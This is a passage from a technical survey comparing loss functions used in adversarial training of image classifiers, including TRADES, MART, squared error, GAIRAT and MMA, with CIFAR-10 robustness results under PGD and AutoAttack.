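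BETA measures robustness nearly as well as the best available attacks. On nine networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. But AutoAttack's targeted attack, also limited to 30 steps, did at least as well on all nine. Adversarial evaluation had therefore already largely corrected the mismatch between cross-entropy and robust error before Robey and colleagues applied the idea to training.

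Changing the attack does not help with the ambiguous input, because with two classes, maximising cross-entropy and maximising the logit difference select the same perturbations. The defender's loss still approaches log 2 as the scores shrink, and only changing that loss can remove the failure. Calibration also motivated TRADES, but Robey and colleagues note that its penalty for unstable predictions is not calibrated either.

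## Changing the loss inside adversarial training

In adversarial training, changing the loss typically raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point or less when the network, data and attack stay the same. Several papers report gains of seven to ten points against PGD, but most or all of the gain disappears under stronger attacks.

Many of these losses compare two sets of class probabilities, p for the unaltered image and p′ for its perturbed copy. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

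KL(p‖p′) = sum over all classes k of pₖ log(pₖ / p′ₖ)

which is zero when the two sets are equal. For the cat image with three classes, the attack changes the probabilities from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.334, 0.556 and 0.109, so the divergence is 0.56. The table gives the value of five losses for this image. In the formulas, y is the true class, r′ is the largest probability of a wrong class under attack, e is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and z′ₖ are the perturbed image's logits.

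| Method | Loss for one image | Value for the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | −log p′_y | 1.10 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | −log p_y + β KL(p‖p′) | 3.53 |
| MART, β = 5 | −log p′_y − log(1 − r′) + β(1 − p_y) KL(p‖p′) | 2.35 |
| Squared error | ‖e − p′‖² | 0.76 |
| One-vs-the-rest | −z′_y + sum over k of log(1 + exp(z′ₖ)) | 2.78 |

Training depends on how a loss changes with the weights, not on how large it is, so a higher value in one row than in another is not meaningful by itself.

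### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change can move across the decision boundary. Plain adversarial training lowers both the natural error and the boundary error with a single loss term. TRADES uses a separate term for each, and a weight β sets the balance between them.

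The theory covers two classes. For a score f and a suitable surrogate loss φ, Zhang and colleagues bound the amount by which robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error. Their bound adds a term for the surrogate loss on unaltered images to the average of

max over allowed x′ of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ )

where λ is a positive constant. The product f(x) f(x′) is negative when the attack changes the sign of the score. They also construct distributions on which the bound is almost exact.

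With more than two classes, TRADES adds cross-entropy on the unaltered image to the KL divergence between the predictions on the unaltered and altered images. This extension is a heuristic and loses part of the guarantee. The theorem requires φ(0) to be at least 1, so a score of zero on both images still incurs a penalty. The KL divergence is zero whenever the two predictions agree, even if both are uncertain, so a network can lower it by becoming less confident without moving its decision boundary.

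The attack during training also changes, since it maximises the KL divergence instead of cross-entropy. The divergence has zero gradient at the unaltered image, so the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

In the original tests, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES at β = 6 had 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Much of that difference probably came from the training schedule, because early stopping later brought plain adversarial training about level with TRADES. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a more closely matched comparison, in which a ResNet-18 was trained five times with each method and tested with AutoAttack. TRADES reached 49.1% robust accuracy and 81.5% standard accuracy, compared with 48.4% and 82.5% for plain adversarial training.

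### How the weight trades standard for robust accuracy

Suppose that 90% of the images in a dataset lie far from every image of another class, and the network classifies them correctly under attack. Another 6% are cats at a point A, and the last 4% are dogs at a point B. The two points are so close that an attacker can turn either into the other. Let a and b be the probabilities of "cat" that the network gives at A and B. These images contribute

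0.06 × [ −log a + β KL(a‖b) ] + 0.04 × [ −log(1 − b) + β KL(b‖a) ]

to the TRADES loss, where KL(a‖b) compares the two-class predictions at A and B. The table gives the values of a and b that minimise it.

| Weight β | Probability of "cat" at A | Probability of "cat" at B | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 100% | 90% |
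| 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 96% | 96% |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 96% | 96% |

With a small weight β, the network tells the cats from the dogs, but an attacker can reverse all of its answers. As β grows, the two predictions move together. When β passes about 1, the prediction at B crosses 0.5 and the network calls the dogs cats. It now gets the dogs wrong (4% of images), but attacks can no longer change its correct answer on the cats (6%). Plain adversarial training would set both probabilities to 0.6, which TRADES also approaches as β becomes very large.

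Real images conflict to different degrees, so accuracy changes gradually. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights, and five of their results are below.

| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers standard accuracy by 3.4 points and adds 15 points of robust accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 5.3 points and adds only 6.

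The figures for small weights may be too high. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES runs produce masked gradients. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. One had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other had higher accuracy under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

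Li and colleagues then repeated training ten times for each of several settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under a random-search attack that doesn't use gradients. At a learning rate of 0.1, all 30 runs with β = 1 were unstable, compared with 17 of 30 with β = 3 and one of 30 with β = 6. Small batches made instability more likely, and it was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

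They trace the failure to the KL term. Neither that term nor the attack that maximises it uses the label. A network can therefore reach a state in which gradient steps hardly change its output but other changes to the input do. In one unstable run, the network became more accurate on the perturbed training images than on the unaltered ones. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

### Squared error in place of KL

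Pang and colleagues objected that a network can give the true probability everywhere and still not minimise the adversarial loss. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for an image and 0.6 for an altered version at the edge of the budget, which looks a little more like a dog. The loss rewards a network for predicting the same probabilities for both, even though the true ones differ.

The self-consistent robust error, SCORE, compares the prediction at each perturbed image with the true probabilities at that same image. Nobody knows those probabilities for photographs, but if the comparison uses a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, SCORE differs from the ordinary adversarial loss by at most a constant C. C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the perturbation budget, averaged over images, so it doesn't depend on the network. Minimising the ordinary loss with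 such a distance therefore also keeps SCORE low.

The same inequality limits how far training should go. If the ordinary loss falls to zero, SCORE can't be below C. Pang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to robust overfitting, but they can't compute C for real images.

The KL divergence is not a distance, because it is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality. But training with plain distances worked less well than training with cross-entropy in their tests, so they settled on squared error, to which a version of the theorem also applies. It may also matter that squared error never exceeds 2, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. A few images the model gets badly wrong can therefore dominate training with cross-entropy.

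The table gives their averages over five ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10. In some runs they also clipped the loss at a threshold.

| Training method | Loss | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | KL or cross-entropy | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Plain adversarial training | Squared error | 82.1% | 49.4% |
| Plain adversarial training | Squared error, clipped | 82.8% | 49.6% |
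| TRADES | KL | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.5% | 49.4% |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.8% | 49.6% |

With ordinary labels, the KL divergence from the label to the prediction equals cross-entropy. In plain adversarial training, squared error adds 1.0 point of robust accuracy, several times the variation between runs. In TRADES it adds only 0.3 points, about as much as the results vary, but raises standard accuracy by 2.0 points. The squared-error runs used half the initial learning rate of the others because each loss did best at a different rate.

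Pang and colleagues also tried squared error in TRADES with a million generated images. A WRN-28-10 went from 60.7% to 61.5% robust accuracy and from 86.0% to 88.1% standard accuracy. A WRN-70-16 gained 0.2 points in robust accuracy and 1.6 in standard accuracy. They trained for half as many epochs as the earlier work with KL, so the comparison may understate the benefit.

The weight β again accounts for some of the difference. These results used β = 4, at which the WRN-28-10 averaged 87.9% standard and 61.1% robust accuracy over repeated runs. At β = 6, it averaged 86.6% and 60.8%, close to the results with KL.

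### Decoupled KL and soft labels

The KL term in TRADES trains the two copies of an image in different ways. For the perturbed copy, it has the same gradient as cross-entropy with p as the target instead of the true label. For the unaltered image, it has the same gradient as the weighted squared error

¼ × sum over all pairs j, k of pⱼpₖ [ (zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ) ]²

if one holds the weights pⱼpₖ and the perturbed logits fixed. The weights shrink as the network becomes confident. For the cat, the weight for cat against dog is 0.844 × 0.114, or 0.096, and at a probability of 0.98 for cat it would be at most 0.02.

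The decoupled KL loss of Cui and colleagues separates these two parts so each can have its own weight. In their improved version, the squared part trains the model's outputs on both copies of the image, and class averages replace the weights of individual images. *D2R* (2025) also combines KL with squared error, on the grounds that KL is sensitive to small shifts in probability while squared error measures the overall deviation.

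A target like p is a soft label, which divides the probability among several classes. Label smoothing is a simpler way to make one. It gives the true class 1 − s and each of the other K − 1 classes s/(K − 1), then uses cross-entropy on the perturbed image:

loss = −(1 − s) log p′_y − s/(K − 1) × (sum of log p′ₖ over the wrong classes)

This loss is lowest when the prediction equals the soft label. With ten classes and s = 0.1, this happens when the true logit exceeds each of the others by log 81, or about 4.4. The network therefore can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, as it can with ordinary cross-entropy. But label smoothing doesn't specify where the decision boundary should lie, so it doesn't guarantee a larger input margin.

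Soft labels may be more useful against robust overfitting. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hard labels often cause this overfitting, and a method that uses the network's own predictions as soft labels to prevent it. This fits the argument behind SCORE, because a soft label allows for uncertainty about an altered picture.

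### MART and misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether adversarial training should treat all images alike. They trained an eight-layer network that misclassified 13% of its unaltered training images, and selected an equally large group of images that it classified correctly. When they retrained the network without perturbing the misclassified images, robust accuracy fell sharply. It fell only slightly when they instead left the correctly classified group unperturbed.

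A weak attack on the misclassified images worked almost as well as a strong one. Changing the loss on them mattered more, and adding a KL term for those images alone clearly raised robust accuracy. The result was MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training. It differs from TRADES in three ways:

- It applies cross-entropy to the perturbed image instead of the unaltered one.
- It adds −log(1 − r′), which penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class.
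- It multiplies the KL term by 1 − p_y, so the term counts most when the network gives the true class a low probability.

For the cat, the factor 1 − p_y is 0.156. For an image whose true class has a probability of 0.1, it would be 0.9, nearly six times as large.

Wang and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD and against PGD with a Carlini–Wagner loss. MMA, in the second row, adapts the perturbation budget to each image.

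| Method | Standard accuracy | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.4% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| MMA | 84.8% | 48.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| MART | 83.1% | 55.6% | 54.9% |

MART gains 8.0 points over plain adversarial training under PGD. Wang and colleagues checked for masked gradients with the SPSA attack, which was no stronger than PGD. When they compared each method's best checkpoint on a WRN-34-10, the gain was smaller, at 5.9 points under PGD and 3.9 under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

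Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks with MART, MMA and two reweighting methods. Almost all of these methods were more robust than plain adversarial training against PGD, but all were less robust against AutoAttack, which requires an image to withstand every attack in a set.

### Budgets and weights based on the margin

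The remaining methods try to enlarge margins more directly. *MMA Training* (2018), short for max-margin adversarial training, argues that one budget can't suit every image because some images are more ambiguous than others. Too small a budget leaves the network fragile, and too large a budget lowers standard accuracy. MMA therefore estimates the input margin of each correctly classified image, perturbs the image by about that amount, and applies cross-entropy to the result. For misclassified images, it applies cross-entropy without a perturbation.

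Wang and colleagues tested MMA with its perturbation budget capped at 12/255. It scored 0.8 points higher than plain adversarial training under PGD and 0.2 points lower under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

GAIRAT, or geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, keeps the budget fixed and changes how much each image counts. It multiplies the cross-entropy on the perturbed image by

w = ½ [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/T) ) ]

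and then rescales the weights so that their average is 1. Here κ is the number of PGD steps needed to change the label, T is the total number of steps, and λ is a constant. The step count stands in for the input margin. With λ = 0 and T = 10, the cat image, which gives way at the fourth step, has a weight of 0.88. An image that lasts until the tenth has a weight of 0.00005, so training almost ignores it.

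Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| 40-step PGD, 5 restarts | 46.1% | 50.3% |
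| 40-step PGD, 5 restarts, logits × 10 | 50.0% | 43.3% |

When each network is judged by its worst result, GAIRAT goes from 7.0 points ahead to 2.8 points behind. More steps alone would not have revealed this, since even 200-step PGD hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. A likely reason is that GAIRAT's logits are close together, so a cross-entropy attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, as it can with MMC networks. Multiplying the logits concentrates the attack on the wrong class with the highest logit. Multiplication weakened the attack on the plainly trained network, whose logits are further apart.

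Kanai and colleagues found the same pattern in the logit margins of training images under attack. An image's logit margin is the logit of its true class minus the largest other logit. Plain adversarial training produced one group of images with large margins and another with margins near zero. With MART, MMA and the reweighting methods, nearly all margins were close to zero, so these methods had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the hard ones.

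A simple calculation suggests why larger weights help so little. If gradient flow could move an image's logits directly, the logit margin under cross-entropy with weight w would grow roughly as log(wt) after a long time t. Multiplying the weight by ten would therefore add only log 10, or 2.3, to the margin. Under the one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, the margin would grow as 2 log(wt).

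Kanai and colleagues use the one-vs-the-rest loss for images with small margins and keep cross-entropy for the rest. They report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than with plain adversarial training, and the best results when they combined their method with TRADES. The calculation alone wouldn't establish this improvement, because scaling up the logits can be enough to increase the logit margin.

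### Results from 2025 and 2026

Gonçalves and colleagues added two loss terms and a small module that can rescale a network's activations to amplify or weaken those that help an attacker. One term penalises the network if its cross-entropy is higher with these activations weakened than with them amplified. The other pulls the logits of clean and perturbed images together and pushes them away from the logits produced with the amplified activations.

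With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 58.7%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 44.3% to 47.3%. In the same test, seven earlier modifications of plain adversarial training changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.9 points. The 3.0-point gain is large by comparison, though it includes the effect of the new module.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train one copy of a network on unaltered images and another on perturbed ones, both with unmodified cross-entropy, and periodically average the weights of the two. They report a better balance between standard and robust accuracy than methods that change the loss. If that result holds up, the trade-off can be managed without a fixed penalty such as the one in TRADES.

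### Gains from the loss and from everything else

The table compares the effects of the loss and other choices on CIFAR-10. Figures are differences in AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255, except in the row marked PGD.

| Change | Network | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of plain adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 0.8 |
| Squared error in plain adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 1.0 |
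| Squared error in TRADES | ResNet-18 | 0.3 |
| Squared error in TRADES, generated images | WRN-28-10 | 0.8 |
| Squared error in TRADES, generated images | WRN-70-16 | 0.2 |
| Different training schedule and checkpoint | ResNet-18 | 4.1 |
| Best checkpoint instead of the last (PGD) | WRN-34-10 | 3.4 |
| WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-28-10, generated images | – | 2.9 |

The 4.1-point gap is between two baselines that should be almost the same. Pang et al. and Gonçalves et al. both applied plain adversarial training to a ResNet-18, with the same batch size, initial learning rate and number of PGD steps. Pang et al. lowered the learning rate later and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out images. Their baseline reached 48.4%, higher than the 47.3% that Gonçalves et al. obtained with their new module and loss terms. A new loss can therefore look like a large improvement if the baseline has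 a poor schedule.

The learning rate can affect robust accuracy more than the loss does. When Pang and colleagues tried three rates with plain adversarial training, accuracy under ten-step PGD ranged from 47.5% to 53.0% with cross-entropy and from 51.1% to 54.6% with squared error.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average at test time. Its effect is harder to assess because Pang and colleagues used it for all their networks trained on generated images. With adversarial training, the MMC loss performed about as well as cross-entropy under AutoAttack.

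Leading models have continued to use cross-entropy in some form. Carmon and colleagues trained with TRADES in 2019, as did the groups that introduced images from diffusion models in 2021. The network that reached 70.69% in 2023 used almost the same procedure as the 2021 groups. These networks apply cross-entropy to unaltered images and add a KL term for perturbed ones. An exception was the squared-error networks of Pang and colleagues, which ranked near the top of RobustBench in 2022. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists cross-entropy, TRADES and MART as the standard objectives on which to build a new method.
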